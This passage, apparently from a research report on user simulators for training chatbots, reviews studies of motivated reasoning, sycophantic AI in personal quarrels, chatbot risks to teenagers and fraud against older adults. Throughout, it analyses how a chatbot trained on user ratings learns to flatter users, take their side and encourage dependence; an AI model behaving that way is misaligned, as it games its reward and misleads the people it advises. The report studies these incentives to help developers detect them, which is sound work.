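A judge can catch some of this manipulation without a realistic simulated user. For example, the developer can check a claim about what most customers chose against sales records. The developer doesn't need to forbid accurate counts, since they can be a good reason to choose something. But checking facts would not catch five agents that truthfully report the same opinion without mentioning that they all run on the same model.

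## Identity-protective reasoning and AI that validates

People tend to move towards what most others seem to believe, but loyalty to a smaller group or the wish to think well of oneself can have the opposite effect. A man whose friends all oppose gun control may find fault with a study that supports it. If he has just shouted at his sister, he may prefer the chatbot that tells him she deserved it. In both cases he judges what he hears partly by whether accepting it would threaten his standing with his friends or his opinion of himself. A policy can exploit this by giving people answers that threaten neither.

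### The cost of accepting a fact

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, call this identity-protective cognition and base their argument on incentives. One voter's opinion on whether a handgun ban reduces crime has almost no effect on the law or on her own safety, so being wrong does her very little harm. If she disagrees with her friends and colleagues about it, she could lose their trust, or even lose work. She can therefore be better off reading the evidence as they do, whether or not she notices she is doing it.

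Kahan and colleagues stress that identity-protective reasoning is rare, because very few facts come to signal membership in a group. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. A simulated user who asks about antibiotics doesn't need a party affiliation, but one who asks about guns or climate change probably does.

### The motivated-numeracy experiment

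In 2013 the researchers gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then read about one fictional study and said what its results showed. Two versions of the study were about a cream for skin rashes, and two were about cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. All four used the same difficult set of numbers. One of the handgun versions looked like this:

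| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose (not shown to participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose less often in cities with a ban, so the correct answer is that the ban was associated with less crime. A reader has to compare proportions to see this. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* describes the common error of comparing only 223 with 107 and concluding that the ban made things worse. Comparing 223 with 75 leads to the same wrong conclusion. The other handgun version swapped the two column headings, so the same numbers counted against the ban.

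Overall, 59 per cent of people got the answer wrong. In the skin cream problem, numeracy helped and politics made no difference, and 75 per cent of the most numerate tenth were right. In the handgun ban problem, only 57 per cent of that tenth were right, and people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 among people with high numeracy.

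Kahan and colleagues explain the wider gap by arguing that people calculate when their first impression is unwelcome. A numerate Democrat who glances at the table above gets the impression that the ban failed, so she looks again and finds the right answer. If the headings are swapped, she gets the impression that the ban worked and stops there. A numerate Republican does the reverse. A less numerate person of either party is more likely to miss the right answer even after a second look.

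### Failed replications

The claim that numeracy widens the gap has never had strong support. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, plus or minus 16. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one successful independent replication, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results.

One of the failures led to a dispute. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman reported finding motivated reasoning in general but said they had "failed to replicate" the numeracy effect. In the emails that followed, reprinted in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their sample was too small and varied too little in numeracy and politics to test his result. Sloman conceded that they had far fewer participants and not many conservatives,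 but replied that each participant had done more tasks and that the results had gone in the opposite direction. Kahan was right that such a study cannot count for much against a larger one, but that doesn't strengthen the original finding.

Stagnaro and colleagues then ran the kind of test Kahan had asked for. They used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many people as in the original study, and confirmed beforehand with one of the original researchers that the sample was suitable. Each person got a table about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was 19 points among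 the less numerate and 2 among the more numerate. This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the difference could be chance.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found that people favoured evidence that fitted their attitudes. Its results on whether numeracy changes this tendency were inconclusive. Political identity therefore seems to affect how people read evidence, but designers have no good reason to make well-educated simulated users more partisan than others in how they read it.

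### Prior beliefs as a rival explanation

Even the 9.3 points might have nothing to do with protecting an identity. Suppose a voter thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that any given study of a handgun ban will find less crime, and she knows that she misreads such tables 30 per cent of the time. She reads one, and it seems to show more crime. The chance that it really does is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37

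She should therefore answer that crime fell, even if she has no group to please. A voter with the opposite expectation who gets the same impression from the table should be 90 per cent sure that the impression is correct. The two would look polarised in the experiment, although both reasoned sensibly from what they already believed.

Stagnaro and colleagues checked this by adjusting for whether the answer fitted each person's prior beliefs about the topic. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when it did, but the effect of political identity only fell from 9.3 to 8.1 points. This is a good reply but an incomplete one, because a few survey questions cannot capture everything a person believes about guns, and some of the 8.1 points may still come from prior beliefs. On the other hand, people get many of those beliefs from their group, so the adjustment removes part of the effect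 it was supposed to isolate.

In the short term, it makes little difference to someone training a chatbot which of the two explanations is right. A user who thinks an unwelcome answer is a mistake will rate it lower, and so will one who finds it threatening. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because showing the calculation should help the first user more than the second.

### Flattery in personal quarrels

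Many people ask chatbots whether they were right in an argument, which puts their opinion of themselves at stake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two of these experiments in detail.

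In one experiment, 804 people read a Reddit post about a quarrel in which the forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They imagined being the poster and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

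| Effect of the flattering AI compared with the critical one | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

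Even a 9 per cent difference in ratings can influence training. Judging by the uncertainty that Cheng and colleagues report for the real quarrels, a randomly chosen rating of the flattering chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the critical one about 59 per cent of the time, which over thousands of ratings gives a clear training signal in favour of flattery.

Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery. They described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view, which may be why people became less willing to apologise. How people judged their own behaviour depended on whose side the AI took, and a friendly tone made no difference.

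Flattery alone may not explain these results, for two reasons. First, neither version of the chatbot in the real quarrels was neutral, so the gap may come partly from people's dislike of a chatbot that condemned them. A developer who compares a flattering chatbot with a balanced one might find a smaller difference. Second, nobody had independently judged the participants' real quarrels, so some of the people who felt less need to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined quarrels avoid this second problem because the Reddit community had judged them.

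It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from protecting one's self-image. If that were the main cause, flattery should raise ratings more in a person's own quarrel than in a stranger's. But quality ratings and willingness to return rose by about the same amount in both experiments. This comparison is rough because the designs differed in other ways. Perhaps people simply prefer an adviser who agrees with them.

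### Whether flattery works on everyone

Cheng and colleagues measured participants' age, gender, race, personality, attitudes to AI and experience with it. None of these significantly changed the effect of flattery on how people viewed the AI. Controlling for them also barely changed flattery's average effect on people's judgements and their willingness to make amends. The researchers conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable groups.

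The broad effect is convincing, but there is weaker evidence that it doesn't differ between people, because such differences are hard to detect. Suppose the researchers had split the 800 people with real quarrels into two equal halves by some trait. The experiment would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if flattery raised willingness to return by about 0.8 points more (on a scale from 1 to 7) in one half than in the other. The average effect was 0.6 points, so flattery could have worked several times better on one half and the experiment might well have missed it. The list of traits also leaves out loneliness, self-esteem and how strongly someone identifies with a political party.

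### Conversations that change minds

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, report that conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted. Some people build much of their social life around such theories, so this is evidence against the strongest version of identity-protective cognition, in which no argument can change a belief tied to someone's identity.

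An argument can change someone's mind and still earn a lower rating than agreement would have, so chatbots still have an incentive to flatter. A developer who rewards high ratings at the end of a conversation could get a chatbot that agrees with people. Rewarding accurate beliefs a month later could instead produce one that corrects them tactfully.

### Language models with and without a party

A simulated user has no friendships or self-image to protect, but it might still have learned to reason like someone who does. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They gave ten language models the materials from four political experiments, published between 2013 and 2016 with 8,558 participants in total, and did not have the models play particular people.

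In one of the original experiments, people read about an American energy law and learned which parties supported it. Some expected to have to justify their party affiliation later, which made them agree more with their party. Others expected to have to justify their opinion of the law, but this had little effect. In other experiments, researchers told people that the parties were far apart on an issue, or cast doubt on the science behind a technology.

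Pate and colleagues compared models with people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model and the people rank the experimental conditions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The highest value was 0.529, for GPT-4o mini in the energy experiment, which means that it ranked roughly three-quarters of the pairs of conditions in the same order as people did. The same model scored −0.258 in another experiment. In the most recent of the four experiments, no model scored above 0.22.

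Many models also refused to give an opinion. Only three of the ten answered often enough to be compared with people in all four experiments. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku left many answers blank only when the prompt mentioned party loyalty. A developer who discarded those blanks would lose simulated users for the prompts that involve identity. Asking models to explain their reasoning produced more answers, but they were no closer to people's.

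These low correlations probably exaggerate the gap somewhat. Some conditions in the original experiments had fewer than 50 people, so even a second group of people would not have matched the first perfectly, and Pate and colleagues don't report how close it would have come. The models were also mostly small or old, and a model with no party affiliation is an odd subject for an experiment on party loyalty.

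According to Pate and colleagues, *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) found that assigning models traits such as political affiliation and gender biased their answers much as motivated reasoning would. But when Pate and colleagues reran their own experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes with detailed personas, including party, ideology and income, no correlation with human responses reached 0.24.

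Both results can be right, because a persona can make a model partisan without making it respond to pressure. In a hypothetical example, a Republican accepts a weak argument for her party's position 50 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent if the chatbot first reminds her what people like her believe. A model playing her might accept it 80 per cent of the time in both cases. It would look partisan next to a model playing a Democrat, so a test that compared the two personas would find motivated reasoning. But the reminder has no effect on the model, so training on simulated users like this one would never teach a policy to use it.

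A model with no persona may instead rate an argument using its own knowledge of the subject, as the simulated ChatGPT users did when they corrected opinions they were supposed to hold. A chatbot trained with such users loses reward for flattering a false belief, so the developer may conclude that training on ratings makes it more honest.

### When the omission is dangerous

Flattery raised ratings, trust and willingness to return in both of the preprint's experiments, so the first of the three conditions holds for any reward based on these measures. OpenAI used a reward of this kind to train the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

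Almost everyone who describes a quarrel would like to have been right, so a policy can take the user's side without any other information about them. To flatter a user's political identity, the policy needs a cue to what that identity is. People often give one in how they ask, as the simulated users did in the political questions of Williams and colleagues.

The simulated users in that study rewarded agreement, so the third condition doesn't hold for every simulator. It holds for simulated users that rate answers only on accuracy, and for those whose political party affects their opinions but not their response to flattery.

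Simulators also leave out the other person in a user's quarrel. If a chatbot persuades a man not to apologise to his sister, he may rate it highly, while the harm falls on her. Simulating the man more realistically would reveal why the chatbot flatters him, but the reward would still not account for the harm to his sister.

A developer can test for this kind of flattery without simulating a user's pride. One simulated user describes the quarrel to the chatbot as the brother, and another describes the same quarrel as the sister. If the chatbot tells each of them that the other was entirely to blame, at least one of those answers is wrong. The same method works for politics. The developer can show the chatbot Kahan's table once as a user who supports gun control and once as a user who opposes it. The chatbot should interpret the table the same way both times, because the numbers are identical.

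## Minors

A 13-year-old who asks a chatbot whether her friends secretly dislike her has less experience than an adult to judge the answer by. Any of the weaknesses covered so far can affect a child, but some may be stronger at certain ages or take a different form.

### What changes with age

Young children often don't recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. Psychologists have mostly studied this with advertising, and they usually find that children begin to understand at around seven or eight that adverts exist to sell things. A chatbot that recommends a game during a friendly conversation gives fewer signs of selling, so children may be older before they recognise its purpose. Researchers disagree about how much recognition helps, because a child who knows that an advert is meant to sell a toy can still want it.

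Children may also trust a chatbot's false claims, because chatbots often sound confident when they are wrong. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that children are more likely to rely on surface cues, such as confidence, when they decide what to believe.

The main concerns in adolescence are sensitivity to rewards, peer influence and weak impulse control. According to the dual-systems model, the brain's response to rewards strengthens around puberty, while self-control keeps maturing into the twenties. In a 2005 experiment by Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg, people played a driving game either alone or with friends. Having friends present increased risk-taking more among 13- to 16-year-olds than among adults aged 24 and over.

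Some researchers dispute the model. It predicts that risk-taking peaks in adolescence, but a 2015 meta-analysis by Ivy Defoe and colleagues found that adolescents took no more risks than children in laboratory tasks, though they took more than adults. Reasoning seems to mature earlier than self-control. By about 16, adolescents do roughly as well as adults on problems they can think through calmly. A 16-year-old might therefore judge an ordinary offer as well as her mother would, but do worse with one that expires in five minutes.

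It is unclear whether a chatbot can exert peer pressure. In 2018 Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated Asch's line experiment with small robots as the group. Children aged seven to nine often copied the robots' wrong answers, while adults did not. A chatbot has no body and usually talks to a child alone, so its influence could be weaker.

Young children also readily attribute life and feelings to machines. Teenagers know more about how machines work, but in a survey described in the Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026), 46 per cent of chatbot users aged 13 to 17 said that using one feels like talking to a human, including 58 per cent of daily users and 34 per cent of others. Frequent use may make chatbots seem more human, or teenagers who already find them human may use them more. The question was also about how the conversation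 feels, so a teenager could answer yes without believing that the chatbot has a mind.

### "Aged 13" in a persona prompt

Writing "aged 13" in a persona prompt does not reproduce any of these differences. It may change the simulated user's spelling, vocabulary and choice of subjects, because the model has learned from text by and about teenagers. But the model still uses an adult's knowledge to recognise a sales pitch, and it has no friends whose approval it could lose.

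A simulated 13-year-old can therefore sound young and still respond to a false deadline exactly as a simulated adult does. A designer would need separate data for different ages to decide how their responses should differ, and 13-year-olds also differ widely from one another.

### What teenagers use chatbots for

Teenagers mostly use chatbots for information and schoolwork. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Of them, 57 per cent had used a chatbot to look for information, 54 per cent for help with schoolwork and 47 per cent for fun. Only 16 per cent had used one for casual conversation, and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, about one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

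Other surveys give higher figures for young people. The Washington Times (2026) reports a RAND survey in which 19.2 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 per cent a year earlier. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* describes a survey of 3,466 teenagers by Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, published in the *Journal of Adolescence* in 2026. In that survey, 60.2 per cent had used a conversational chatbot, and 49.2 per cent of those users had turned to one for emotional or mental health support. That is about 30 per cent of all the teenagers surveyed, or two and a half times Pew's figure for the same ages.

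The wording of the questions may explain part of this gap. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He might describe that as schoolwork, emotional support or both.

Hinduja and Patchin also asked about bad experiences. The table's first column of figures comes from HealthDay (2026), and the second is the first multiplied by 60.2 per cent, the share who had used a chatbot.

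| Reported experience | Share of chatbot users | Approximate share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable | 32% | 19% |
| They felt manipulated or pressured | 23% | 14% |
| The chatbot encouraged unethical or illegal acts | 19% | 11% |
| The chatbot gave false information about them | 17% | 10% |
| The chatbot encouraged risky behaviour or self-harm | 15% | 9% |
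| At least one of 13 harms | 47% | 28% |

The university's release gives the last figure as a share of all the teenagers surveyed, but *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) gives it as a share of chatbot users.

The 23 per cent doesn't measure how often chatbots manipulate teenagers, because some teenagers will have missed manipulation that hid its purpose and others may have felt pressured by a message that was only clumsy. The survey also included no adults for comparison. Thirteen-year-olds reported several of the harms more often than older teenagers, although they were about as likely to have used a chatbot. This may be because they are easier to pressure, use different products or interpret the questions differently.

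Pew's figures suggest that most teenagers don't confide in chatbots. Seeking support from one isn't harmful in itself, and a chatbot can direct a child to an adult who can help. But a small percentage can be a lot of people. The RAND figure corresponds to roughly 8.2 million young Americans, and the targeting policy in the report's first example needed only 2 per cent of users to be gameable. A chatbot can also flatter or pressure a pupil who only wants help with an essay.

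The surveys don't establish whether emotional use of AI worsens young people's mental health. KJZZ reports that students who used AI when in distress were more likely to have poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts. The JED Foundation, which ran that survey, cautions that distress may lead students to use AI this way, rather than the reverse.

### Simulated teenagers written by clinicians

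*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 chatbots treat teenagers in difficult situations. Clinicians who work with adolescents wrote 106 scenarios about people aged 13 to 17, on subjects such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. It followed the clinicians' plan for what the teenager would reveal and when, but adapted each message to the chatbot's last reply.

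The researchers also varied the teenager's reactions. When a chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, they continued the conversation twice, once with the teenager accepting the suggestion and once with the teenager declining it. They did the same when a chatbot refused a request or asked about something the teenager had not yet revealed.

Each chatbot was tested with and without a teen-aware system prompt. A system prompt is the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a conversation. The teen-aware prompt stated that the user was 13 to 17 and told the chatbot to put safety first, avoid encouraging dependence and direct the teenager to people who could help. Another language model judged the 32,555 conversations on 22 criteria. A chatbot counted as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed that criterion in any copy of the conversation.

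| Type of failure | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt worked best on behaviour it named, such as encouraging dependence. Even there, many replies improved only from a fail to a partial pass, and the share that fully met the standard rose from about 4 to 18 per cent. The prompt did not help chatbots respond to a teenager who only hinted at suicide.

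Chatbots also failed more often under pressure. When the teenager pushed back against a refusal instead of accepting it, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and by 9.9 points with it. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it.

Four clinicians checked the realism of ten conversations, in half of which GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager. They rated its realism "very realistic" seven times and "mostly realistic" five times. Clinicians also rated realism in 30 conversations that the researchers used to check the judge, but no adolescents checked any of the messages. Clinicians can recognise an implausible disclosure but may not notice slang that a 14-year-old would find absurd.

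The judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91 per cent of ratings, but most of these concerned whether a criterion applied. The comparison included only 58 ratings of how well a chatbot had done, and agreement on those was more moderate.

The more important limitation for testing manipulation is that the researchers chose the simulated teenager's reactions. SAFE-Teen can show that a chatbot gives in when the simulated teenager pushes back, but not how often real teenagers push back or whether they would believe a bad answer. Because the simulated teenager doesn't rate the chatbot either, the test can show that a trained chatbot mistreats people who write like teenagers, but it cannot predict what a chatbot would learn from teenagers' feedback.

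### A month with simulated children

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated longer relationships in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*. Their simulated users belonged to four age groups (3 to 6, 7 to 13, 14 to 18 and 19 to 29) and talked to a companion for up to seven turns a day over 30 days. The researchers tested six language models as the companion.

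Each simulated user has psychological variables between 0 and 1, such as separation anxiety or confusion about whether machines are alive. At the end of each day, a language model reads the conversation and decides how much each variable should change:

sₜ₊₁ = clip(sₜ + Δs, 0, 1), where |Δs| ≤ 0.2

Here sₜ is the variable's value on day t, Δs is the change, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Separation anxiety can therefore rise from 0.3 to 0.9 in three days but not overnight. The simulator turns the new values into a first-person monologue. The next day, a model uses this monologue and memories of earlier conversations to write the child's messages.

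This design lets a chatbot's behaviour change the simulated user, which giving a fixed age in a prompt does not. But the researchers chose the limit of 0.2, and a language model estimates each change. Shen and colleagues report no comparison with real children, so a simulated four-year-old may become attached much faster or slower than a real one.

Another model scored each day's conversation for safety from 0 to 4 (safest). Its scores agreed well with three experts' scores on a sample of 100 episodes. The average was about 2.64 for the 19- to 29-year-olds, 2.91 for the youngest children and 3.17 for the two groups in between. These averages don't show that chatbots are more dangerous for young adults than for ten-year-olds, because each group faced different risks and used a different product. For example, the younger schoolchildren had a study assistant, while the young adults had a highly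 human-like companion.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that short tests overestimate safety, especially for adolescents. For each day, they calculated the share of trials whose average score so far was at least as high as the score on day one. This share starts at 100 per cent by definition and can fall even if the chatbot never gets worse. If a chatbot scores 3 or 4 each day with equal probability, half of the trials start at 4, and their averages stay below 4 once the chatbot scores a 3. The share therefore falls to about 50 per cent and averages 52.6 per cent over the month.

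Shen and colleagues report averages ranging from 51.3 to 56.1 per cent for the four age groups. Their curves are therefore weak evidence that safety declined, or that a test has to run for 20 days as they suggest. Comparing average scores in the first and last weeks would be more informative.

The test's results on intimacy with adolescents fit better with other research. All six models scored lower with moderately vulnerable users than with highly or less vulnerable ones. Explicit distress may trigger safeguards that hints of distress do not. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that stating a user's vulnerability could make a large model look safer.

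### Adults writing children's lines

Cha and colleagues criticise existing child-safety tests for using prompts that sound as if adults wrote them and for counting a refusal as a safe answer. They interviewed 19 practitioners who work with young people, including social workers and therapists, about chatbot replies to invented messages from children in trouble. The practitioners often thought a refusal could do harm, because a child who already expects no help may stop asking for it.

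Practitioners also found harm in replies that contained nothing prohibited. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked a chatbot for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and the practitioners objected to a reply that helped with the gift and ignored the age difference. A child might well rate that reply positively.

The practitioners sometimes disagreed about the same advice. When one chatbot told a child to talk to their mother, one practitioner approved and another thought it could be very dangerous in that situation. Expert judgement cannot fully replace evidence from young people. The study also used single chatbot replies to messages that adults had created with a language model.

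That evidence is hard to get. Research with minors often requires parental consent, and Cha and colleagues note that the children at highest risk are the least likely to join such studies. Those who do take part may hide sensitive facts if they can't count on confidentiality. Records of real conversations are also scarce. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* analyses what young people typed into AI apps, and reports that little is known about how children use chatbots in everyday life. Those keystrokes can help a designer imitate children's language, but they don't show how a reply affected the child.

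Researchers often pose as teenagers instead, and their results vary. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that most chatbots offered crisis resources in some of these tests. In another, which used a fictional 13-year-old's profile and described struggles with self-harm, 44 per cent of responses contained harmful content. Without a representative set of real conversations, it is hard to tell which results are closer to what children experience.

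Researchers could partly validate simulated minors without exposing children to harm. With consent, they could have 13-year-olds and adults choose between two harmless puzzles after either a plain or an overconfident recommendation. If overconfidence swayed the 13-year-olds more, simulated users of those ages should show the same difference. The experiment would still under-represent children whose parents refuse consent or whom researchers cannot reach.

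### Systems that know a user's age

Companies increasingly try to identify minors. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate whether people are under 18 from how they use ChatGPT, and that it would apply the stricter settings for minors when in doubt. Character.AI went further the next month and said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. State legislatures also considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, 16 of which became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

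SAFE-Teen suggests that such measures could help, but its prompt combined the user's age with detailed safety instructions, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from knowing the age alone.

Age prediction also makes mistakes. Suppose 10 per cent of users are minors, and a system detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults. One in ten minors would get the adult version, and a third of the flagged users would be adults, who may have to prove their age.

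Relying on people to state their age works even less well. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Excluding minors may also leave some without help when they have nobody else to ask, which several of the practitioners thought could be worse than imperfect support. Children who get past the check will use a product designed for adults, so its developers should test it with simulated minors too.

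A policy that receives an age estimate during training can also use it as a cue for manipulation. Even without an estimate, a mention of a teacher or next week's maths test often reveals a user's age, so the second of the three conditions for a dangerous omission is easy to meet. The first condition holds if the reward includes minors' ratings, purchases or time spent, and exploiting minors increases any of these. Tactics that work on adults, such as pleading with a user who wants to leave, probably work on many teenagers too, but it is unknown whether they work better on teenagers.

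The third condition holds for a simulated user whose age changes only how it writes. It also holds when Shen and colleagues' simulated children become more attached, if that attachment never affects the reward. Developers could reduce the incentive to exploit minors by leaving their ratings, purchases and time spent out of the reward. But the reward would still include data from a 12-year-old who had registered as an adult if the system failed to identify the child as a minor.

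## Older adults, cognitive decline and AI-assisted fraud

Age is a rough guide to vulnerability in later life, as it is in childhood. Several things tend to change as people grow old, and each helps fraudsters in a different way. Memory and judgement may decline. A widow may have nobody left to ask for a second opinion. Savings are often near their peak, so there is more to steal. Someone who got her first smartphone at 70 may have less practice at recognising fake messages. These changes don't always occur together. A retired accountant, for example, may have large savings and an excellent memory. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* likewise treats wealth, cognition, decision-making and social connectedness as separate changes.

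In 2015 Mark Lachs and Duke Han proposed the term "age-associated financial vulnerability" for a pattern of financial behaviour that puts an older person at risk of losing enough to change her quality of life dramatically. The behaviour must also differ markedly from how she handled money when she was younger, which excludes someone who has always gambled. Because the condition is a change from earlier behaviour, nobody can recognise it from a single conversation, and most simulated users have no earlier behaviour to compare.

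### Losses by age

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime in the United States. The table uses figures from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The last column shows losses divided by complaints.

| Age | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
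| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

Reported losses among people aged 60 and over rose by 59 per cent in a year. This group also filed the most complaints, but it spans several decades. People aged 60 and over filed about 30 per cent of the online fraud complaints from people aged 20 and over who gave their age, roughly their share of the adult population.

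Younger people complain more often about some crimes but lose less each time. People in their twenties filed 4,555 complaints about fake jobs and lost about $7,300 on average, while people aged 60 and over filed 2,853 and lost about $27,600. The oldest group, however, filed 45 per cent of all complaints about fake technical support.

Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) note in *Age differences in trust and fraud* that research has reached no consensus on whether older or younger adults fall for fraud more often. AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people, found that 41 per cent of adults aged 50 and over had been victims of fraud, compared with 35 per cent of those aged 18 to 49. This doesn't settle the question, because the older group has had more years to encounter fraud.

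The larger losses may partly reflect wealth, since a 25-year-old with $3,000 cannot lose $38,500 of savings. The average loss is therefore a poor measure of how easily someone is deceived, and a designer who used it to set the gullibility of simulated users would be mistaking wealth for poor judgement.

Official figures also miss most fraud. People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, up from about $600 million in 2020. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the agency estimates that the true figure for 2024 was between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method of calculation. Even the low estimate is more than four times the reported total, and the width of the range shows how little is known about unreported losses. For 2025, the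 FTC has reported losses of $15.9 billion across all ages, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026).

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. It received 22,364, with reported losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. People aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of these complaints and accounted for 39 per cent of the losses ($352 million).

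A complaint counts as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI, so these numbers don't measure how much money AI helped criminals steal. The count misses victims who never suspected that a voice was cloned. It may also include people who lost money to a fake "AI trading" firm run entirely by humans. Investment scams made up about 70 per cent of the AI-related losses, so this second error could be large.

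### Scam awareness and later dementia

Patricia Boyle and colleagues at Rush University in Chicago followed 935 older people who had no dementia at the start. According to the university's *Scam Susceptibility May Be Early Sign of Dementia*, participants answered five questions about matters such as their willingness to listen to sales pitches, then took yearly cognitive tests for an average of six years. About 150 developed Alzheimer's dementia, and another 255 developed mild cognitive impairment, a greater loss of ability than normal ageing brings.

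2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* (2019) reports that each one-point drop in scam awareness was associated with a 56 per cent higher risk of Alzheimer's dementia (95 per cent confidence interval 21 to 101 per cent). Autopsies of 264 participants also linked low awareness to more of the brain changes that accompany the disease.

Susceptibility to scams is more likely to be an early effect of Alzheimer's disease than a cause of it, as the disease may affect judgement before memory tests detect it. An earlier study, *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, supports this. Among 334 people with no cognitive impairment, those whose cognition had declined faster over about the previous five and a half years were more susceptible to scams. A designer who gives poor judgement only to simulated users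 with a diagnosis would therefore leave out many of the people at risk.

Both studies relied on questionnaires, but in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (2023), Yu, Mottola and colleagues staged a scam. They invented a government agency and contacted 644 people, whose average age was 86, by post, phone and, where possible, email to warn that someone might have tampered with their retirement benefits. Of the 203 people who spoke to the supposed official, 106 expressed no suspicion or gave personal information. Nearly 5 per cent of all 644 gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

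The people who went along with the caller had lower scam awareness and financial literacy than those who were sceptical, but they were not significantly older, lonelier or more trusting. In the published figures, 15 of the 19 people with dementia who spoke to the caller went along (79 per cent), compared with 91 of the 184 without it (49 per cent). The dementia group is very small, but the scam also worked on many people whose memory was fairly good. The experiment had no younger group, so it cannot show whether 40-year-olds would have done better.

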